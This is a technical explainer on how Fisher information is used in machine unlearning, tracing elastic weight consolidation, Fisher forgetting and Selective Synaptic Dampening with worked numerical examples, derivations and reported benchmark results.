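# Fisher information in machine unlearning: from elastic weight consolidation to Selective Synaptic Dampening

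## Fisher information, elastic weight consolidation and the problem of unlearning

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. One family of methods for neural networks relies on Fisher information, a measure from statistics of how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2016, uses this measure for the opposite problem, preserving a network's ability to do an old task while it learns a new one. EWC finds the weights that the old task needs and keeps them close to their old values. From 2019 onwards, unlearning researchers used the same measure to find weights to disturb or shrink. The main question about their methods is whether they erase information or only keep it out of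 the model's outputs.

### Why a model should forget

The best-known reason for unlearning is privacy law. The European Union's GDPR, the California Consumer Privacy Act and Canada's PIPEDA give people some right to have a company erase their data, but Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, point out that a model may have memorised the data the company deletes. Other reasons are quality and security. Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh (2021), in *Selective Forgetting of Deep Networks at a Finer Level than Samples*, give the example of a training set with computer mice among its animal pictures. They also describe an attacker who plants photographs of people in particular glasses so that a face-recognition system later admits anyone who wears them. Repairing a poisoned model is less demanding than honouring a deletion request, because it has to remove the harm to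 the model's behaviour but may leave a trace of the data.

Unlearning divides the full training set $D$ into the forget set $D_f$, which someone wants removed, and the retain set $D_r$, which is everything else. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning as successful when models that train on $D$ and then unlearn $D_f$ follow the same distribution as models trained without $D_f$. The definition compares distributions because training is random. Two runs on identical data end with different weights, so different weights don't show that the training data differed. Retraining from scratch on $D_r$ meets the definition automatically, so the retrained model is the usual standard for judging methods that need less computation.

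A model retrained without the forget set can still classify some of it correctly. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, removed 100 images of one class from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and retrained. The new network still classified about 81% of the removed images correctly because it had learned the class from the other examples. An unlearning method that drives accuracy on such images to zero has therefore gone further than retraining would.

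Retraining takes roughly as much computation as the original training, and each deletion request requires it again. *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) notes that a deployed language model may receive hundreds or thousands of requests. A developer can't simply subtract one record's contribution, because every training update depends on all the updates before it. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the data into shards, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote, so that a request affects only one shard. This made unlearning 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the much harder ImageNet collection, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a pretrained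 network reduced that loss to about two. The developer also has to adopt the scheme before training, so it can't be used on an existing model.

Researchers usually check unlearning done without retraining by running a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model whether a given example was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often behave differently on examples they trained on. They trained "shadow models" on their own data, recorded the outputs for members and non-members, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, its median accuracy was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*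 (2019) mostly uses a cruder rule, which guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence is very high. After successful unlearning, an attack should do no better than it does against a model retrained without the deleted data. However, a failed attack is weak evidence of unlearning, because a better one might succeed, and an attack that uses only outputs cannot rule out that information remains in the weights.

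### Fisher information, true and empirical

Let $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ for input $x$. The derivative of $\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ with respect to one weight $\theta_i$ tells how that log-probability changes as the weight moves. Its average over labels drawn from the model's own predictions is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one and what one label gains the others lose. The average of its square is generally not zero, and this is the Fisher information of the weight:

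$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Changing weight $i$ by a small amount $\delta$ shifts the predictions by about $\tfrac12F_i\delta^2$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Practitioners therefore usually keep only the diagonal, which gives one importance score per weight but ignores how weights act together. The scores depend on the data, so $F_f$, $F_r$ and $F_D$ denote the diagonals computed on the forget, retain and full sets.

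As an example, a model with a single weight $w$ predicts label 1 with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-wx})$, and $p=0.9$ for the input $x=2$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $w$ is $(1-p)x=0.2$ for label 1 and $-px=-1.8$ for label 0. The Fisher information for this input is the average of the squared derivatives, weighted by the model's own probabilities, which is $0.9\times0.04+0.1\times3.24=0.36$, or $p(1-p)x^2$.

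The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead of averaging over labels. If the true label is 1, it is $(1-p)^2x^2=0.04$, a ninth of the true Fisher. If the example is mislabelled as 0, it is 3.24, nine times the true Fisher.

Most uses of these scores treat them as the curvature of the loss, which is how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. For logistic models like this one, the true Fisher is exactly the curvature, 0.36 whichever label the data contain. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) shows that for deep networks with the usual losses, the true Fisher captures one part of the curvature, and the part it omits shrinks as the model fits the data better. For the empirical Fisher to match the curvature, the model must also be able to reproduce the process that generated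 the labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's size, to recover that process. Ten examples with $x=2$, nine with label 1 and one with label 0, meet both conditions in the small model, and the empirical average is $(9\times0.04+3.24)/10$, again 0.36.

Large networks tend to break the second condition, because they can fit almost every training label. Suppose the small model reaches $p=0.99$ on a correctly labelled example. The true Fisher falls to about 0.04 and the empirical one to 0.0004, so the true Fisher is now 99 times as large as the empirical one, up from nine times. Kunstner and colleagues add that saving computation is a poor reason to use the empirical version, because drawing one label per input from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher with the same amount of computation.

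### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then trains on task B usually loses task A, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, whose journal version followed in 2017, added a penalty to the loss for task B:

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

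Here $\theta^*_A$ holds the weights at the end of task A, $F_i$ is computed from task A's data, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight back to its old value, and the spring is stiffer where the Fisher score is higher. With $\lambda=100$, moving the small model's weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.18 under the true Fisher and 0.02 under the empirical one.

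The penalty comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of the weights given both tasks satisfies

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_A,D_B)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)-\log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term, the posterior after task A, therefore contains everything the network learned from task A. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a real network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, using the Fisher score of each weight as its precision (the inverse of its variance). The logarithm of that Gaussian is $-\tfrac12\sum_iF_i(\theta_i-\theta^*_{A,i})^2$ plus a constant. Dropping the constant, changing the sign and multiplying by the tuning factor $\lambda$ gives the penalty.

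Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the old tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally protected the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second, while EWC preserved the first and learned the second. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), which reuses the original title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, also found much less forgetting with EWC, although the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

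Another of the original experiments is more relevant to unlearning. The DeepMind team trained an agent on one Atari game and then added random noise to its weights. Noise in inverse proportion to the Fisher scores hurt the agent's play less than equal noise on every weight, so the scores do rank weights usefully. But noise restricted to directions that the Fisher rated as having no effect did just as much harm as the inverse-Fisher noise. The scores therefore underestimated the importance of some directions, which is a problem when they are used to decide what can be safely damaged.

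Ranking weights by curvature is older than EWC. Optimal brain damage, a pruning method that LeCun and colleagues published in 1990, deletes the weights whose removal should increase the loss least. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) explains that the method assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient is zero, and that weights do not interact. Deleting a weight is then estimated to increase the loss by $\tfrac12H_{ii}\theta_i^2$, where $H_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the loss. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) describes the Fisher as the usual substitute for $H_{ii}$. In the small model with nine labels of 1 and one of 0, the formula estimates that deleting $w$ increases the loss by 0.22. The actual increase is 0.37, because curvature at one point only roughly predicts the effect of a large change in the weight.

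Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no code and did not specify how they computed the scores, so later programmers chose their own methods. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these methods on Split CIFAR-10, which divides the ten classes into five successive tasks. Each accuracy below is an average over 30 runs with the best $\lambda$ for that method.

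| How the code computes the Fisher | Final accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Every label, weighted by the model's probabilities | 84.91% | 972 s |
| The same, on a sample of 500 examples | 84.57% | 668 s |
| One label per example, drawn from the model | 83.77% | 817 s |
| Empirical, the label in the data | 83.28% | 817 s |
| Empirical, in batches of 128 | 83.38% | 667 s |
| No EWC | 69.53% | 627 s |

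The batched version adds up the gradients of many examples before squaring, so gradients of opposite sign cancel. If the ten examples above form one batch, nine gradients of 0.2 and one of −1.8 sum to zero, and the weight gets a score of 0 even though the curvature is 0.36. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version, and van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common one in the field.

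Every version of EWC does far better than training without it. The exact version beats the empirical one by 1.6 points, or about 1.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, which is only suggestive. The choice of version has a much larger effect on the $\lambda$ required. On an easier digit benchmark, all five versions reached about 99%, but the batched one needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did. A $\lambda$ copied from another codebase can therefore make the penalty far too weak or too strong. It also matters when the scores are computed. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) found that scores computed from loss gradients after convergence gave a penalty about one ten-thousandth the size of the ordinary loss, which had no effect on training. Its remedy was to compute the scores at the tenth pass through the data,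 while the gradients were still sizeable.

### From protecting weights to damaging them

Fisher information estimates how important each weight is to a dataset, so it can also identify weights that can be changed with little harm to performance on that dataset. Unlearning researchers have used it in three ways. Fisher forgetting, from Golatkar and colleagues, adds random noise to the weights, with more noise on those less important to the retain set. Selective Synaptic Dampening, from 2023, shrinks weights that are much more important to the forget set than to the full set. Other methods remove the forget set's influence by further training and keep EWC in its original role, as a penalty that protects retained knowledge. The stability term in *Partially Blinded Unlearning* (2024), for instance, becomes the EWC penalty when the Fisher matrix is diagonal.

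Protecting what a network has learned can hinder unlearning. Hayase and colleagues assumed they had no access to the retain set, so they trained the network to give random labels on the forget set and used an EWC penalty to preserve the rest of its knowledge. This worked fairly well for forgetting a whole class of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 1.2% on the forgotten class and from 87.5% to 81.9% on the other nine. Removing a backdoor was harder. They stamped a pattern of white tiles on the training images of one class, then tried to make the network ignore the tiles, using clean copies of the stamped images. Accuracy on tiled images from the other classes improved but stayed around 50%.

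Hayase and colleagues believe the Fisher scores were the cause, because scores from the original model also contain the information to be forgotten. They did not test this, and they describe the scores inconsistently. Their formula averages over all the original data, but their description of the experiment leaves out the stamped class. Their explanation is still plausible. Suppose the forget set is a tenth of the data, and a weight scores 2 on it but only 0.01 on the retain set. The score on the full set is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times2=0.209$, so the penalty on changing that weight is about 21 times as strong as the retain set warrants. Leaving the forget set out of the scores would remove this excess, but the penalty would still pull every weight towards values that the forget set helped to determine.

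Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Heng and Soh (2023), in *Selective Amnesia*, a method for image generators, rearrange the EWC derivation to isolate the posterior given the retain set alone:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D_r)=-\log p(D_f\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_f,D_r)+C$$

Scores from the full set are correct under this equation if the first term subtracts the forget set's contribution. Training on random labels subtracts nothing, so the extra stiffness stays. Heng and Soh could not use direct subtraction either. When they tried to lower the likelihood of the digit 0 in a small generator, the model still produced 0s and its other digits got worse. They instead trained the model to produce noise for the unwanted class and replayed generated samples of the other classes.

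In their CIFAR-10 tests, with airplanes as the class to forget, the penalty did little without replay. With replay and $\lambda=10$, an outside classifier assigned the model's "airplanes" a 15.6% probability of being airplanes, compared with 97.9% originally and 10% for pure noise. Without replay, the probability was 73.7%, and the error score for image quality on the other classes rose from 9.08 to 126. With replay, raising $\lambda$ to 100 increased the airplane probability to 23.5%, which is consistent with the concern that a strong penalty preserves the forget set. But lowering $\lambda$ to 1 gave 70.0%, so the penalty's strength cannot be the whole explanation.

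The direct remedy is to compute the scores on the retain set alone. *AIM* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, does so once, before unlearning begins. After unlearning, the retain-set scores in the model's image encoder had a cosine similarity of 0.67 to 0.79 with the stored ones, where 1 would mean the same pattern, so the stored scores became somewhat outdated but kept much of their pattern. This method requires access to the retain set, which Hayase and colleagues had ruled out. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) avoids that requirement by computing the scores on the forget set and taking the inverse square root. A forget-set score of 4 becomes a stiffness of 0.5 and a score of 0.01 becomes 10, which lets the weights that the forget set uses most change more easily. However, a low score on the forget set is no evidence that the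 retain set needs the weight.

In language models, the advantage of using Fisher information over a good competing method can be small. *FIRM* (2026) uses Fisher information to protect retained knowledge when several parties jointly train a model without pooling their data. In a test on Llama-3-8B, FIRM and a competing method both reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers for the forgotten text to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 61.12% before unlearning to 58.57% with FIRM and 57.52% with the competing method.

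## 2019 to 2020: Fisher forgetting adds noise to weights

Deleting a digit classifier's "9" output stops it from answering "9", but the remaining weights still hold information about 9s. Golatkar and colleagues wanted a definition of forgetting that required removing this information too. They posted their method, Fisher forgetting, in 2019 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2020.

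### A definition based on the weights

Suppose an attacker has the whole network and can calculate anything from its weights $w$, such as its confidence on an image or the time it needs to learn some images again. Golatkar and colleagues call any such calculation a readout function, $f(w)$. They call the unlearning step scrubbing, $S(w)$, and require that no readout reveal whether the network ever saw the forget set:

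$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over outcomes drawn from $P$, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. $S_0$ can be any function that does not use the forget set. In practice it adds noise, so the comparison is with a retrained model plus noise rather than the retrained model alone.

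A small divergence between the two distributions of weights guarantees a small divergence for any readout an attacker might choose, because no calculation on the weights can make the distributions easier to tell apart.

Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the definition and ruin the model. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum they call the Forgetting Lagrangian, which adds the loss on the retain set to the divergence:

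$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{S(w)}\big[L_{D_r}(w)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)$$

A larger $\lambda$ buys more forgetting at a greater cost in accuracy. (This is a different $\lambda$ from the one in EWC.)

The divergence in this formula compares all the networks that training might produce, and nobody can calculate that distribution for a deep network. Golatkar and colleagues replace it with an upper bound that compares pairs of training runs with the same random seed $\epsilon$, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples:

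$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)\le\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D,\epsilon)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r,\epsilon)\big)\Big]$$

For a fixed seed, training on the full set gives weights $w$, and training on the retain set gives $w'$. Suppose scrubbing moves $w$ to $h(w)$ and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, and the retrained weights receive the same kind of noise. The divergence for that seed is then $\tfrac12(h(w)-w')^T\Sigma^{-1}(h(w)-w')$. For a single weight with a gap of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 0.5 nats of information, and a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves 0.02. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Scrubbing can therefore reduce the remaining information by moving $h(w)$ closer to $w'$, adding more noise, or both.

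### From a Newton step to noise

If the loss on the retain set is quadratic and training has converged, one step closes the gap completely. With $B$ as the matrix of second derivatives of the retained loss, this Newton step is

$$h(w)=w-B^{-1}\nabla L_{D_r}(w)$$

For example, suppose the retained loss for one weight is $2(w-1)^2$ and training on the full set ended at $w=1.2$. The gradient there is 0.8 and the curvature is 4, so the step subtracts 0.2 and moves the weight to 1, where retraining would have ended.

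Real losses are not quadratic, so the step misses by some error. Golatkar and colleagues assume that this error is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_h$ and ask how much noise should cover it. Noise raises the expected retained loss by $\tfrac12\mathrm{tr}(B\Sigma)$, while the forgetting term is $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_h)$, which falls as the noise grows. The sum is smallest when

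$$\Sigma B\Sigma=\lambda\Sigma_h$$

For one weight with curvature $b$, error variance $\sigma_h^2$ and noise variance $s$, the sum is $\tfrac12bs+\lambda\sigma_h^2/(2s)$. It is smallest at $s=\sqrt{\lambda\sigma_h^2/b}$, which gives the noise a standard deviation of $(\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}b^{-1/4}$. If the error is equally large in every direction, the same result holds for the whole network, with $B^{-1/4}$ in place of $b^{-1/4}$.

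For a deep network, Golatkar and colleagues approximate $B$ with the true Fisher information and keep only its diagonal. They found the diagonal too crude for the Newton step but good enough for setting the noise, so they dropped the step:

$$S(w)=w+(\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}\,F_r^{-1/4}\,n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

Fisher forgetting omits the Newton step and only adds noise, so the noise has to cover the whole distance between the original and retrained weights. For linear models, where the full matrix is more manageable, *Certifiable Machine Unlearning for Linear Models* (2021) keeps both the step and the noise.

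If an important weight has a retain-set score of 16 and an unimportant one has a score of 0.0001, the factor $F_r^{-1/4}$ is 0.5 for the important weight and 10 for the unimportant one, so the unimportant weight gets 20 times as much noise. Noise with standard deviation $s$ raises the retained loss by about $\tfrac12F_rs^2$, so the noise on the important weight still raises it 400 times as much.

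In their supplement, Golatkar and colleagues report that $F_r^{-1/2}$ worked better than the power they had derived. The factors become 0.25 and 100, and the noise on each weight adds the same amount to the retained loss. The condition $\Sigma B\Sigma=\lambda\Sigma_h$ gives this power if the original and retrained weights differ more in flat directions of the loss than in steep ones. That is more plausible than an equal difference in every direction, because the data barely constrain a weight that hardly affects the loss. Variational forgetting, a variant that searches for the most noise that can be added without raising the retained loss too much, also leads to $F_r^{-1/2}$ when the loss is quadratic.

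The scores in the formula come from the retain set alone, which later papers often get wrong. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, describe the noise as proportional to a weight's relative importance to the forget set compared with the retain set. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) describes it as proportional to scores from both sets. These descriptions may stem from the original paper's interpretation of the noise as destroying weights that were informative about the forget set but not the retain set. A developer who no longer has the retain set but stored the curvature for the full set can still compute the retain set's curvature by subtracting the forget set's share.

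Suppose two weights both score 0.01 on the retain set, but one scores 2 on the forget set and the other scores 0. Fisher forgetting gives both a noise factor of 3.2, although only the first is related to the data to be forgotten. When the forget set is 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $F_r$ is almost the same as $F_D$, so the noise should be almost the same whichever 100 images are removed.

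### Errors, relearning and the Streisand effect

Golatkar and colleagues tested two small networks, a shortened All-CNN (a network made of convolutional layers) and a ResNet-18 with half the usual filters and no final block. They pretrained each network on a 100-class dataset, then fine-tuned it on ten classes from either CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10, a set of celebrity faces they drew from VGGFaces2. They then tried to make the network forget either 100 images of one class or the whole class.

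They compared Fisher forgetting with four simpler methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set at a slightly higher learning rate. Negative gradient trains the network to increase its loss on the forget set, and random labels trains it on wrong labels for those images. Hiding removes the class's row from the final layer or, according to the supplement, replaces it with random values, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The table gives percentage error rates for All-CNN on CIFAR-10, averaged over three seeds.

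| Method | 100 images: forget | 100 images: retain | 100 images: test | Class: forget | Class: retain | Class: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained model | 19.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 21.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Negative gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 100 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.8 | 88.1 | 0.0 | 20.7 |
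| Hiding | 100 | 9.9 | 21.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Fisher forgetting | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.8 | 100 | 2.6 | 23.7 |
| Variational forgetting | 6.3 | 8.8 | 20.9 | 100 | 2.3 | 22.8 |

On the 100 images, Fisher forgetting comes closest to retraining in forget-set error, at 23.3% against 19.3%. However, its test error is 19.8% against 14.6% for retraining, and it misclassifies 8% of the retained images. The close match in forget-set error is also partly luck, since the gap was wider in three other experiments. For 100 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet, the error was 16.0% against 25.2% for retraining. On Lacuna-10, it was 8.0% against 15.3% with All-CNN and 17.7% against 29.0% with the ResNet. Some of the forget-set error must also come from general damage to the model. The results don't include a separate error for retained images of the same class, which would show whether the noise hurt accuracy more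 on the 100 images than on the rest of their class.

When a whole class is to be forgotten, hiding matches retraining almost perfectly on all three error rates, although it removes nothing from the earlier layers. Golatkar and colleagues therefore also measured relearning time by training each scrubbed network on the full set again and recording the first epoch, or pass through the data, at which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. The networks from all four simpler methods relearned the forgotten images quickly, which suggests that the information was still in their weights. The networks from Fisher and variational forgetting took longer, closer to a network that had never seen the images. Relearning time is better evidence than the error rates, but it favours any method that damages the network, since a damaged network may be slow to learn anything.

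An unlearning method can also make the forgotten data more conspicuous. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, the common name for attempts at suppression that attract attention. A network retrained without the forget set is somewhat less confident on that set than on its training images. After training with random labels, the network's confidence on the forget set was concentrated near chance, unlike its confidence on either trained or unfamiliar images. An attacker could pick out the forgotten images by the network's unusually low confidence on them. After Fisher forgetting, the spread of confidence was closer to the retrained network's.

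### How much the bound guarantees

Unlike the simpler methods, Fisher forgetting comes with an upper bound on the information that remains about the forgotten data. Golatkar and colleagues tested a logistic regression problem small enough that they could use the full procedure and train 100 times to see the distributions of weights. Less than 1 nat remained. For the 100 CIFAR-10 images in All-CNN, the bound was 33,400 nats, or 334 per image.

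The label of an image with ten possible classes carries at most 2.3 nats. Whether an image was in the training set is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most 0.69 nats, and an attacker could learn it for all 100 images from 69 nats. The bound is nearly 500 times that. Even the lowest bound in any of the deep-network tests, 2,600 nats for 100 Lacuna-10 faces in the ResNet, allows 26 nats per image. The real leak may be far smaller, but the bound doesn't establish that. *Evaluating Machine Unlearning via Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) calls Fisher forgetting an imperfect approach without any guarantees, which fairly describes the version for deep networks.

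The bound is so large because it sums contributions from every weight. If each of a million weights differs from its retrained value by a quarter of the noise's standard deviation, each contributes only 0.03 nats, but the total is about 31,000 nats. Many of those differences may not change what the network does.

Calculating the bound requires the retrained weights, and a company that has those no longer needs to unlearn. The bound should also be an average over many seeds, but Golatkar and colleagues say they computed it with one.

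The approach depends on stable training: removing a few examples must change the final weights only a little. Deep networks trained from scratch are often unstable because small early differences can grow. Pretraining helps because the runs with and without those examples start from the same weights and have less time to drift apart. Golatkar and colleagues checked the loss along a straight line between the original and retrained weights and found it convex and almost flat, as their derivation requires. But the bound does not cover the pretraining data, so the forget set must not overlap with it.

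A later test shows how easy it is to miss that condition. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) used the original code to make a ResNet-18 forget 100 of 1,000 images drawn from five CIFAR-10 classes. They had pretrained the network on all of CIFAR-10, so even their retrained model had already seen the forget set. This weakens any comparison on the forgotten images, but the loss of accuracy is clear. Retain-set accuracy was 92.7% after Fisher forgetting and almost 100% after retraining, while test accuracy was 88.8% and 94.8%, respectively.

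### Moving the weights before adding noise

*Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) attributed the lost accuracy to the distance between the original and retrained weights, because noise large enough to cover that distance also destroys retained knowledge. Its new method restores the missing step in a different way.

They also gave a deeper reason why the Newton step fails. A network with more weights than training examples has many directions in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so $B$ has no inverse and can't be used to work out where retraining would end along them. The new method treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, a reasonable approximation during short fine-tuning. For a linear model, the final weights can be computed using the neural tangent kernel, a matrix of how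 similar the output gradients are for each pair of examples. Golatkar and colleagues use it to predict the final weights with and without the forget set, shift the network's weights by the difference, and add Fisher noise to cover the remaining error.

They tested this on sets of 500 images, 25 of them to be forgotten. The new method's error rates, relearning time and membership inference attack results were close to those of a retrained model. Fisher forgetting had high errors on the retain and test sets. They also warned that it may cause a Streisand effect, in which the attack classifies the forgotten images as training data less often than it would with a retrained model.

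The paper also bounds what an attacker can learn from a limited number of queries without access to the weights. This bound grows with the number of queries instead of the number of weights, and at the same accuracy it was orders of magnitude lower than the bound for an attacker who has the weights. It is lower partly because it ignores differences in the weights that never affect the outputs, but it no longer applies if someone releases the model. Carefully chosen queries can extract more than ordinary ones, and querying with images from the forget set revealed more about that set than querying with unrelated images.

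The calculation was hard to scale because it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every combination of retained image and class. For 475 images and five classes, the matrix has about 5.6 million entries. Removing 100 images from the whole of CIFAR-10 would require about 250 billion. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledged that the method was not ready for production use.

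## 2023 to 2024: Selective Synaptic Dampening shrinks weights

Fisher forgetting sets its noise from the retain set alone, so it also disturbs weights unrelated to the forget set. Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) instead compares each weight's importance to the forget set with its importance to the whole training set. It shrinks the weights that are far more important to the forget set and leaves the rest unchanged. Foster and colleagues expected such weights to exist because large networks memorise some of their training examples. They consider it harmless for a network to recognise that a picture contains a person, but think unlearning should remove specialised knowledge such as which person it is.

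### From deleting weights to shrinking them

The simplest version of the idea sets to zero every weight with a forget-set score above zero. The model would forget the data, but most weights probably have a score above zero, so it would lose nearly everything else too. A stricter version zeroes a weight only when $F_f>\alpha F_r$. With the threshold $\alpha$ at 10, this spares any weight that is not more than ten times as important to the forget set as to the retain set. But a weight just over the threshold then gets the same treatment as one far above it. The final version therefore multiplies each selected weight by a factor $\beta$ that falls as the weight becomes more specialised:

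$$\theta_i'=\begin{cases}\beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } F_{f,i}>\alpha F_{D,i}\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \beta_i=\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_{D,i}}{F_{f,i}},\,1\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the selected weights shrink, and has no connection with the $\lambda$ in EWC or Fisher forgetting.

Suppose three weights all equal 0.6, and their ratios $F_f/F_D$ are 2, 12 and 50. With $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$, the weight with ratio 2 stays at 0.6. The weight with ratio 12 has a multiplier of 0.083 and falls to 0.05, and the weight with ratio 50 has a multiplier of 0.02 and falls to 0.012.

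The paper's pseudocode does not quite match this equation. It takes the smaller of the shrunken weight and the original, which leaves negative weights unchanged. For example, a weight of −0.6 with a ratio of 12 should shrink to −0.05, but the pseudocode keeps −0.6 because it is the smaller number.

The final version also replaces $F_r$ with $F_D$. The retain set changes with every deletion request, so a developer would have to recompute $F_r$ for each one. With $F_D$, the developer can compute the scores once, store them, and discard the training data. Foster and colleagues argue that this loses little accuracy, because the forget set is usually so small that the two scores are nearly identical.

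That is true of most weights, but not of the highly specialised ones that SSD is meant to find. Consider again a weight that scores 2 on the forget set and 0.01 on the retain set, where the forget set is a tenth of the data. The weight is 200 times as important to the forget set as to the retain set, but its score on the full set is 0.209. The ratio that SSD uses is therefore only 9.6, and SSD would not select the weight at a threshold of 10.

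### A ceiling on the ratio

This example reflects a general limit, which follows from the definitions. If each score is an exact average over examples, $F_D$ is a weighted average of $F_f$ and $F_r$:

$$F_D=\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}F_f+\frac{|D_r|}{|D|}F_r\;\ge\;\frac{|D_f|}{|D|}F_f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{F_f}{F_D}\le\frac{|D|}{|D_f|}$$

The ratio cannot exceed 100 for one class of CIFAR-100, 20 for one class of CIFAR-20 (the same images in 20 broader classes) or 10 for one class of CIFAR-10. With $\alpha=10$, SSD would therefore select no weights when used to forget a CIFAR-10 class. Because of an averaging error, the released code's scores are not bound by this limit. A developer could also avoid the limit by subtracting the forget set's share from the stored $F_D$ to recover $F_r$.

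The definitions also imply that SSD is close to pruning. Every selected weight has a ratio above $\alpha$, so its multiplier is below $\lambda/\alpha$, or 0.1 at the usual settings. For a CIFAR-20 class, the ceiling on the ratio also keeps the multiplier at or above 0.05, so every selected weight loses between 90% and 95% of its size. This leaves little of the gradual treatment that motivated the final version. Foster and colleagues used $\alpha=50$ and $\lambda=0.1$ for a set of celebrity faces, which reduces every selected weight to less than 0.2% of its original value.

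The evidence on whether shrinking weights is better than zeroing them is mixed. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening*, varied both settings on one CIFAR-100 class and found that $\lambda$ had little effect unless it was exactly zero, which noticeably reduced the model's accuracy. They suggest that a zeroed weight can act like a dead neuron. But a weight shrunk to a hundredth of its size should behave almost the same way, so the difference is hard to explain.

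Liu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning with Fisher Masking*, set the 2% to 4% of weights with the largest difference $F_f-F_r$ to zero, then fine-tuned on the retain set. Even before fine-tuning, a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 forgot the chosen class, and its accuracy on the other classes was 86.2%, compared with 85.0% originally. Across 16 combinations of network and dataset, however, average accuracy on the other classes fell from 74.2% to 67.4% when the weights were zeroed, then rose to 76.3% with fine-tuning.

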